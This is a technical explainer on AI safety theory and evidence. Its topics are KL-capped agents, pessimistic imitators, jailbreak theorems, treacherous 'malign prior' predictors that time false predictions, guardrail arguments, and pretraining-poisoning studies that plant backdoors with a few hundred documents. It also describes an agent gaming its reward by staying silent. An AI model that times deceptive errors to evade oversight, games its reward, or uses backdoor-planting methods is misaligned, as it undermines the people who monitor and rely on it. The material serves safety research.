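Δ is roughly the length of a description of the event, the reward and the score to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. It doesn't depend on how the person behaves or how long the agent acts afterwards. If Δ were 200 bits and the agent took a million actions, the average would be 0.0002 bits per action. This matters if the highest-reward strategies are bad, such as taking control of the reward itself, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a very capable agent.

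More training data hardly helps. It makes simple events less likely to be new, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe cap rises extremely slowly.

The weakness comes from using an imitator in place of the trusted person, not from using KL divergence. If the agent were compared with the person directly, a finite cap on KL(agent‖person) would rule out anything the person never does, whereas a cap of 0.01 on total variation distance would still let the agent do something disastrous 1% of the time.

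Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. An agent based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. A cap limited its KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) over an episode of 256 tokens. The agents learned to say nothing, either always or as often as the cap allowed, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used much of their KL allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted silence. When another model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

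A policy that the imitator would follow one time in 22,000 diverges from the imitator by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher like this, so the agents were probably further from human text than from Mixtral. Longer episodes with the same total cap did not make silence less frequent, which suggests that the total divergence matters more than the average per token. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, since silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, and neither the model nor the training was strong enough to show the predicted failure in full.

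### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair uses a *pessimistic* imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda developed earlier. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

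If the set includes the candidate that describes the person correctly, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. KL(agent‖imitator) is then at least as large as KL(agent‖person), so a cap on KL(agent‖imitator) also caps KL(agent‖person). A Bayesian mixture instead guarantees a lower bound, since its probabilities are never less than w times the true ones. Log loss requires this lower bound, but the mixture can still give probability to actions the person never takes.

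The set must be large enough to keep the correct candidate. A candidate stays in if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all candidates at least as plausible, itself included. If the correct candidate starts with a weight of one in a million, any α below one in 100 million keeps it in the set forever with at least 99% probability. A smaller α is safer but keeps more candidates, so the imitator asks for help more often. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so that probability exceeds 10%, for example, only finitely many times.

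Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include every plausible candidate. A person must also be available to help, and an agent that stays close to human behaviour may be less able to outperform people. The fix seems sound in theory, but no current language model uses it.

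### Prompts that bring out a rare component

A prompt can raise the weight of any source in an exact mixture, including one that behaves badly. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, every sentence has a score between −1 and 1 for a given behaviour, such as politeness. The model is a mixture of two distributions over whole texts, a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − w.

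They make two assumptions about the bad component. Its average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also stays distinguishable from the good one, so that each further sentence drawn from it provides at least β bits of evidence, on average, that the bad component is producing the text. Then for any ε there is a prompt of about

( log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + 2 ) / β

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

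The proof uses Bayes' rule. The bad component starts log(1/w) bits behind and gains β bits per sentence, so it eventually dominates. With w = one in a million, β = 5 bits and ε = 0.01, six sentences are enough. If w is a million times smaller, the number rises only to ten.

A model can have this property even if its excess log loss is small. If the training text contains such a source, a model with zero excess has the property, because correct prediction requires switching to that source. If the desired source never behaves badly, a badly behaved component with a weight of one in a million adds only 1.4 millionths of a bit to the average loss on a text.

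Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three common safeguards. A fixed instruction at the start of the context lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more text to outweigh them. Choosing the best of n responses adds only log(n)/β sentences to the required prompt, which is two for 1,000 responses when β is 5 bits. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory.

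The theorem's assumptions exclude many behaviours that a model has a finite probability of showing, although their abstract describes the result as applying to all of them. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in 1,000, no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. We can still write this model as a mixture of two components, for instance by separating texts that begin with a bad sentence from the rest. But the bad component behaves normally after its first sentence, which violates the assumption that it is bad after every prompt. The theorem may also not apply to a model that can disregard part of its context or switch back to good behaviour partway through a text.

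The theorem shows that if a model contains a persistently bad component and updates on its prompt as a Bayesian mixture would, making that component rare is not enough to prevent bad behaviour. Whether trained models meet these conditions is an empirical question. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, and the prompt used in the proof is sampled from the bad component, which nobody can isolate in a real model.

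Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without splitting the model into two components. They divide a prompt into a subject and a way of asking about it, and let an adversary change only the way of asking. They assume that the subject alone determines which responses are possible, and that safety training makes harmful responses less likely without removing them. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that some way of asking will elicit a harmful response. As in the previous argument, much of the conclusion depends on an assumption about what remains in the model after safety training.

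Both results concern models that an adversary can influence only through the prompt and that nobody adjusts during use. Wolf and colleagues suggest an alternative, *representation engineering*, in which developers add vectors to a model's internal activations while it runs. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) measures how the same kind of behaviour score changes as the added vector grows. It also measures helpfulness, because a vector that changes one behaviour can affect everything else the model does.

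## Predictors that err at chosen moments

Log loss depends on how improbable a predictor made an outcome, not on how much the outcome mattered. A predictor that gives probability 1/1,024 to what happens loses 10 bits, whether the prediction was about a comma or an explosion. If its total loss exceeds the source's by at most 100 bits, it can still make ten such predictions about events to which the source gave probability 1. Ruling out even one such error about an explosion would require a bound below 10 bits.

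Smaller errors can do more damage for the same number of bits. Suppose an operator takes an action whenever the predicted chance of disaster is below 1%. If disaster is certain, a prediction of just under 1% has an excess of about 6.6 bits, so a bound of 100 bits allows 15 disasters. If the true chance is 10%, the same prediction has an excess of only 0.21 bits. The bound allows about 480 such decisions, and we should expect about 48 of them to end in disaster.

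The danger depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a predictor makes a billion predictions, five of them critical, and makes 10-bit errors on ten of the billion. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any of them hits a critical prediction is about one in 20 million. If something directs the errors to the critical predictions, all five can be wrong without increasing the total excess loss. That something can be an attacker or a planning agent outside the predictor, or it can be inside the predictor itself.

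### A hypothesis with aims of its own

Some candidates in a Bayesian mixture over programs may simulate a world with agents in it. Such an agent might work out that someone is using the program's output to make decisions. It could then predict accurately for years before giving a false prediction when that would best serve its aims. A candidate that behaves this way is called *treacherous* here. A related term for trained networks is *mesa-optimiser*, a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

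Until a treacherous candidate makes its false prediction, no data can distinguish it from an honest candidate that makes the same predictions. The ratio of their weights doesn't change, as it didn't for the two programs that labelled outdoor photographs correctly. Suppose only these two candidates remain, and the treacherous one is 10 bits shorter, so it has 99.9% of the weight. When it makes the false prediction, it gives the true outcome a probability of 2^−20, while the honest candidate gives it a probability of 1. The mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about 1/1,024 and loses 10 bits. After the update, the treacherous candidate has only 0.1% of the weight.

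That loss of weight does not deter a candidate that can achieve its goal with one false prediction, for example by persuading someone to hand over control of a computer system. A candidate also loses no weight for a false prediction if nobody learns the true outcome. A false warning about an action can persuade people not to take it, so they never find out what would have happened.

The weights give a more specific limit than the general bound. Suppose ordinary data have eliminated everything except one honest candidate and some treacherous ones, which together have r times its weight. The honest candidate's share is 1/(1 + r), so the mixture's expected excess from then on is at most

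log(1 + r)

bits. If r is 0.01, this is 0.014 bits, which leaves almost no room for a serious error. If r is 2^100, it is 100 bits. The bound therefore protects us well if honest programs outweigh treacherous ones, and poorly if they do not.

### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that Solomonoff induction may give treacherous programs a lot of weight. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* lists some of the discussion that followed, including Mark Xu's longer account, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) presents the argument as a story about two universes.

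In the first universe, Predictoria, someone uses Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. The second, Adversaria, has simple laws and produces a civilisation that wants to influence other universes. This civilisation runs simulations of Predictoria that match it exactly until just after an important decision, and then changes what happens. A short program can be a treacherous candidate by simulating Adversaria and outputting the observations from one of these simulations.

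A program's weight depends on its length. The honest program must specify Predictoria's laws and where in Predictoria the observations are made, while the treacherous one must specify Adversaria's laws and where the simulation runs. Wyeth used to think that the treacherous program had no advantage, because it also has to pick out the right planet. Wyeth now thinks it may have one, because Adversaria's civilisation would simulate only decision-makers, which narrows the search. Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data come from a machine that somebody uses rather than from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify this. Wyeth does not know whether specifying Adversaria's laws would take fewer bits than those extra ones.

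Wyeth also lists many obstacles. Life has to evolve early in Adversaria, since a very late time could take too many bits to specify. The civilisation needs enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and it may have to coordinate with rivals. Programs that predict an intervention also lose weight each time an important moment passes without one, though this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any real machine could only approximate Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth leaves open whether the argument applies to an approximation. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts that a malign program would need a more efficient prediction algorithm than the system running it, but says such gaps in efficiency are very common.

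### What each side of the dispute establishes

Two commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether a bound on total loss solves the problem. One proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of its programs and has the same kind of bound as in *From SLT to AIT*. When asked how we could know that the resulting predictor would have no goals of its own, this commenter cited the bound.

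The other commenter replied that the time limit would exclude any exact simulation of our universe. The dominant program would then be whatever predicted well within the limits, perhaps a general learning algorithm with goals. Such a program would predict so well on average that its loss would be far below the bound, and it could choose when to be wrong. It could also make false predictions about actions that nobody was likely to take. The commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could exclude such programs.

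The bound limits the expected total log loss over all predictions, including those on rare inputs. The defender is therefore right about how much it covers, and the critic's description of such bounds as asymptotic or average-case doesn't fit this one. Because the total is limited, a treacherous program can't keep misleading the mixture forever.

The bound does not exclude a few well-timed errors. A limit below 10 bits requires an honest candidate with a prior weight above 1/1,024. At most 1,023 candidates can have that much weight, and a general-purpose predictor has to cover far more sources.

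The critic has shown that the bound allows such errors, but not that they would happen. The mixture can give the truth a probability of 1/1,024 only if candidates that predict wrongly hold nearly all the weight at that moment. The two commenters also disagreed about whether this was likely. The defender thought a learning algorithm running the right program would almost never be the shortest way to write that program, while the critic thought the description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than that of a learning algorithm.

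A program loses weight for every bit of log loss on the data so far, as well as for every bit of its length. Suppose an honest program is 10,000 bits long, and 8,000 of those bits are facts about the world. A 2,000-bit learning algorithm that has to infer those facts will lose about 8,000 bits while doing so, and end up with about the same weight. It will end up with more weight only if its starting assumptions suit the world better than the mixture's own prior does. Nobody has shown how often that would happen.

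### An imitator that asks when models disagree

The pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can tolerate treacherous candidate models, even when they hold nearly all the weight, because it gives each action at most the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. The 2021 post announcing the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents it as a way to limit what a mesa-optimiser could accomplish.

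Their main theorem covers an environment that never resets, so the imitator cannot practise and start again. It assumes that the correct model of the person has positive prior weight. If an event would be unlikely were the person always acting, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The imitator also asks for help less and less often.

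Asking is fairly safe because it can raise the probability of an event by only a limited factor. Suppose that at some step the imitator asks with probability θ, and the person would take a given action with probability p. The imitator chooses that action itself with probability at most p, and the probability that it asks and the person then chooses the action is θp. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ)p. If the imitator asks with probability 1/2 at ten steps and never at any other, no event becomes more than 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely as it would be if the person were acting throughout. An event that the person would cause with probability one in a million then has a probability of at most 58 in a million.

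The theorem has to allow for an imitator that never completely stops asking for help, and its guarantee is looser. Christiano asked whether the imitator's chance of causing a catastrophe could be kept within a factor of 1 + ε of the person's. Cohen replied that the closest result had a constant of about 40 and also depended on the correct model's prior weight. He suspected that this looseness came from the proof rather than the algorithm.

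Christiano's larger concern was the number of questions. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of them correct, and N important decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong model predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest are correct. In every case one model disagrees with all the others, so all N decisions require a question. The number of questions is then about 1/w, where w is the correct model's prior weight, while a mixture's total log loss grows only like log(1/w). Christiano thought that w might be below 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

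Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, and that the proven limit is worse, but thought the case unrealistic because most wrong models would soon fail on ordinary observations. During that phase, the number of questions grows only logarithmically. Afterwards, the number depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's, and Cohen did not think it would be very bad if it were proportional to this ratio.

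Another commenter turned this into an algorithm for a simplified case, with two possible actions and models that make no random choices. Suppose the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the correct model has at least δ. Discard every model below δ. If the models that recommend one action outweigh the others by more than ε, take that action, since the treacherous models cannot have changed the result. Take it also if no remaining model recommends the other. Otherwise, ask. The number of questions is then roughly

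log(1/ε) + ε/δ

At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once only about ε of the weight remains, each question eliminates at least one model with a weight of δ or more. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, the first stage takes about 20 questions and the second about 1,000.

Christiano accepted this answer for the simplified case, but thought ε/δ could well be 2^100 or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, a treacherous model would produce that ratio by being only 100 bits shorter than the honest one, a ten-billionth of the length. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous one has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole program. A short program might generate a long description of a person and then run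 it, and the short program could be the treacherous one.

Christiano and Cohen did not resolve this. If Cohen is right, the simplest accurate model is already safe, and the imitator hardly needs to ask for help. Cohen accepted this, and described the research on asking for help as insurance in case his view is wrong. If Christiano is right about the ratio, the imitator remains safe but asks for help so often that nobody could use it.

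Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. If many of them err at the same moment, one answer from the person can eliminate them all. Cohen expected the errors to cluster somewhat, because some moments matter much more than others and no single model benefits from using up the person's time. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid erring when the imitator was likely to ask the person.

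Even a small ratio would leave practical problems. Christiano noted that efficient learning algorithms tend to find and run one good model, so comparing many would multiply the computation needed for every prediction. It might also be unsafe for many systems to stop and wait for people at the same time.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies similar caution to an agent that need not imitate anyone. A guardrail checks each action the agent proposes. It keeps posterior weights over a countable list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It rejects the action if that probability is too high under the most cautious plausible theory. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* explains and criticises the result.

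In a simple form, the theorem says that if the true theory has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory with weight at least δw

The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises in expectation. *Ville's inequality* then says that the chance of this quantity ever exceeding 1/(δw) is at most δ. Otherwise the true theory stays among the plausible ones, and the highest probability that any of them gives is at least as high as the true one. The observations can depend on one another in any way. (For independent observations there is also a limiting result, in which a single cautiously chosen theory eventually gives an upper limit on the true probability.)

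A treacherous theory cannot get a harmful action approved by predicting that it is safe, since the true theory can still block the action, but it can block a harmless action by predicting harm. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, the cutoff is one in 100 million, so up to 100 million theories could be plausible at once, and any one of them can block an action.

The theorem guarantees nothing unless the true theory is on the list with positive weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this makes the reasoning close to circular. Checking that the list contains a theory that is right about every relevant harm would mean checking that the system understands the world well enough, which is the problem the guardrail was meant to solve.

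This objection is strong for a short list of theories but weaker for a very broad one. A list of all computable theories contains the true one if the world is computable, and nobody has to identify it. But a list that broad makes w tiny. If w is 2^−1,000, some theory above the cutoff will probably predict harm from almost any action, and the guardrail will block nearly everything. The theorem also treats harm as a well-defined yes-or-no event, and how to define harms described in ordinary language that precisely remains an open problem.

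### Training that gives no reason to deceive

The imitator and the guardrail both assign explicit weights to a list of candidates. Training a neural network instead produces a single network, and a treacherous algorithm could be hidden anywhere in it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper comes from LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, and sets out a safety argument for a design called Scientist AI.

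The predictor assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" does not count as evidence that anyone has measured such an acceleration. Training pushes the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of releasing an answer, and a guardrail uses these forecasts to withhold any answer that would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

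Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm above an agreed limit, as judged by the exact posterior. They group predictors into bands of similar training loss and prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ enrichment × dangerous fraction

The dangerous fraction is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. The enrichment is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. If the dangerous fraction were one in a trillion and the enrichment 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The bound follows from averaging over the bands. The argument compares predictors with similar losses, so it does not rely on a low loss to exclude treacherous ones.

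The difficult part is showing that the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 safety-critical replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous fraction would be 10^−20,000. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Training could enrich for dangerous predictors only by accident, because it contains no signal about the consequences of predictions.

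The number is tiny because the harm requires many independent errors. If one wrong approval were enough, the same calculation would give 1%. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it offers much less protection against a single well-timed mistake. Errors in a network can also share a cause. If one predictor in a million had an internal fault that lowered all 10,000 estimates of harm, at least about one predictor in a million would be dangerous, however unlikely 10,000 separate errors would be. The theorem would still hold because it does not assume independence, but its limit would be far weaker.

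They reply that such a broad fault would usually raise the loss and move the predictor into a different band. But the theorem uses the worst of all the bands, and some bands contain mostly untrained networks. An untrained network's predictions may barely differ between releasing an answer and withholding it, in which case it never triggers the guardrail. In the chatbot example it would approve every reply, and nearly all the predictors in its band could be dangerous. A refined version of the theorem in the paper's appendix weights each band by how often training reaches it, which would confine this problem to early training.

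The argument also uses the exact posterior as its standard of safety. It assumes that a guardrail using this posterior would keep the total risk within the limit over the whole period of use, and that the data and the prior are neutral. The theorem does not cover harm from hazards that the posterior misses. The case for accuracy also assumes that the class of models contains a correct one, that the data are informative enough, and that the predictor interprets statements as people intend.

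Christiano's argument casts doubt on the assumption about the prior. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, they expect it would appear in the predictor's explanations and raise the predictor's estimates of harm. They would be right if the model described a malicious agent acting in our world. But the program that simulates Adversaria outputs false predictions about our world, which could include a low probability of harm. If such programs dominated the posterior, the harmful action would be approved, and a predictor that copied the posterior would count as safe under the theorem.

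The paper leaves other problems open. A network could contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations, and the theorem does not cover adversarial queries or agents built on top of the predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier version of the proposal on the last point. Even if the predictor has no goals, a theorem about its training cannot stop someone from connecting it to software that does.

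A fallback argument does not depend on enrichment. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as the ideal one. Like other convergence results, this does not establish when the predictor becomes safe, and a dangerous predictor could appear before then.

Nobody can compute the enrichment or the dangerous fraction directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that the dangerous fraction is small, but finding none would not prove it.

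## Measuring rare behaviour in trained models

A test may find nothing wrong with a model only because the bad behaviour is rare. Researchers can check how much ordinary tests miss by planting a rare behaviour in a model and then running those tests.

### Planted behaviours

In a *poisoning* attack, someone adds documents to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

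At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. With 250 documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest models, even though the documents' share of the data was more than 20 times smaller.

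Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller studies. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, a chat model with 8 billion parameters learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present but still refuse them otherwise. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch.

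Gu and colleagues' thresholds may explain part of this, since larger networks can learn rarer facts. But when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data fourfold for models of the same size, the attack worked about equally well. A single rule also takes up much less capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run an attacker's program. The table gives the success rates after all training for two types of trigger.

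| Parameters | Trigger type A | Trigger type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are shares of about 1,000 test prompts, and a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the attacker's command. A share of 92.7% could mean a success rate per attempt of 7.9%, if every prompt were equally susceptible, or of 92.7%, if some prompts always worked and the rest never did. The largest model's success rate stayed above zero even when one training token in 200,000 was poisoned.

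The poisoned models looked normal on clean inputs. They issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of test prompts and in at most 0.06% on attack prompts without the trigger. After the initial training, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. After all the training, those with the more effective kind of poisoning got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model.

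These results show that a model can do as well as its clean counterpart on ordinary tests even though a short piece of text makes it misbehave. They don't show how often harmful behaviours arise without an attacker, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones in use.

### The effect on average loss

Suppose, generously, that learning the planted behaviour saves a model 20 bits on every poisoned token. For the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, this would lower the average training loss by about 0.00003 bits per token, which is 300 times smaller than the 0.01 bits by which Feder and Urbanke's best networks missed the exact predictions. For Hu and colleagues' main dose of 0.1%, the saving could be up to 0.02 bits per token, and for their lowest dose up to 0.0001. There would be no saving on held-out text without the trigger.

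Any reduction in log loss also favours learning the planted behaviour. The h/p limit on rare inputs does not rule out this bad behaviour, because the training distribution contains it and a model with zero excess log loss would reproduce it.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run by changing 1.8% of the 210 billion tokens used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The changes included 235 million tokens of poisoning, and one of the planted behaviours was to repeat the prompt after a trigger. The model did this much more often when the trigger was present, yet its loss curve on held-out text is hard to tell apart from that of the unmodified model on a graph. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the modified model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%. The standard error of each score is about 0.5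 points, so this difference could easily be chance.

### What a test without failures proves

If average loss can't reveal a rare failure, the obvious alternative is to run the model many times and count failures. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

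and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A test with no failures in n trials therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a million give one of three in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of three in a million would mean 7,500 failures a day.

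Estimating a small failure rate p takes even more trials than putting an upper bound on it. The number of failures in n trials has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million trials. With far fewer than 1/p trials, the number of failures observed is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

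The 3/n rule also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A million successes on prompts without a trigger are no evidence about prompts with one. If an adversary can make some inputs C times more likely than they were in the test, where C is the coverage ratio, the limit becomes 3C/n. After a million trials, this limit is useless once C reaches about 330,000.

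### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* can estimate a small probability with far fewer trials. Instead of drawing inputs from the distribution of interest, P, we draw them from another distribution, Q, under which failures are common. We then correct for the change by giving each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x):

failure rate under P = average over Q of [ P(x)/Q(x) if the model fails on x, otherwise 0 ]

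For example, suppose the model fails on one input in a million under P and on half of inputs under Q, and each failing input is 500,000 times as likely under Q as under P. Among 1,000 inputs from Q there will be about 500 failures, each with a weight of 1/500,000. Their total weight divided by 1,000 is about one in a million, which matches the failure rate under P.

The estimate is correct on average, but a poor choice of Q can make it badly wrong on most runs. If Q almost never produces half of the failing inputs, a typical run misses them and gives half the true rate. The average is correct only because a few runs include one of these inputs and give it a very large weight.

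Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two versions of importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each network read a random string of tokens and output its most likely next token. The methods estimated the probability that this output was a particular target token. The strings came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or common English words, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each network on 4.3 billion inputs. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the network, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

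Both versions build Q from the target's *logit*, the score that the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The first makes tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's logit, treating each position in the input separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target's logit is high. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

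### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

Their main method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the network's final activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. For example, suppose the target appears only when two numbers inside the network are both unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both are large on one input in 100 million. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven have a large first number and about as many have a large second number, but almost certainly none has both. Pairing every first number with every second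 number gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, of which about 43 have two large numbers, so the estimate is one in 100 million. A shortcut avoids examining the pairs one by one.

The estimate can be very wrong if the two numbers are not independent. If they are always large together, the true probability is one in 10,000, and the estimate is 10,000 times too low. If they are never large together, the true probability is zero. Wu and Hilton found that their method stopped improving with more samples while it was still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that the error came from wrongly assuming independence, not from having too little data.

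They scored each estimate s of a true probability t by

t/s − ln(t/s) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and a perfect one scores 0. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
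| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and the random walk did best on the largest network, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Even so, an estimate that is nearly 4 times too low or 11 times too high would score 1.48.

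All these estimates apply only to the input distribution the researchers specified. If an adversary makes an input more likely, the failure rate can rise by a factor of up to the coverage ratio. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in use. They have in mind a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. But the probabilities then become very small. If a prompt has 20 tokens and each is equally likely to be any of 50,000, every prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Ruling out a single bad prompt would require an estimate accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero, whereas the rarest targets in the experiments had a probability of 10⁻⁹.

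### The link to adversarial training

Developers could also use an estimate of a failure rate to reduce that rate. If the estimate changes smoothly with the network's parameters, they can adjust the parameters to lower the estimate.

With importance sampling, this amounts to *adversarial training*, an established method in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and then train the model to behave well on them. If the search finds no failures, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero and adversarial training has no examples to train on, although failures may still exist.

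Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate without an example of a failure, so it could still guide training when the search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives that code an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. They continue to study extrapolation for this reason, even though it did worse in their tests. Their experiments measure only the accuracy of the estimates, not whether training a model to lower an estimate would lower its true failure rate. Training might instead make the estimate too low, for example by making the two parts of the activations less independent.

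### How to score an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gives zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Among other things, the adjustment replaces zeros with a small positive number. It couldn't be made in real use, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

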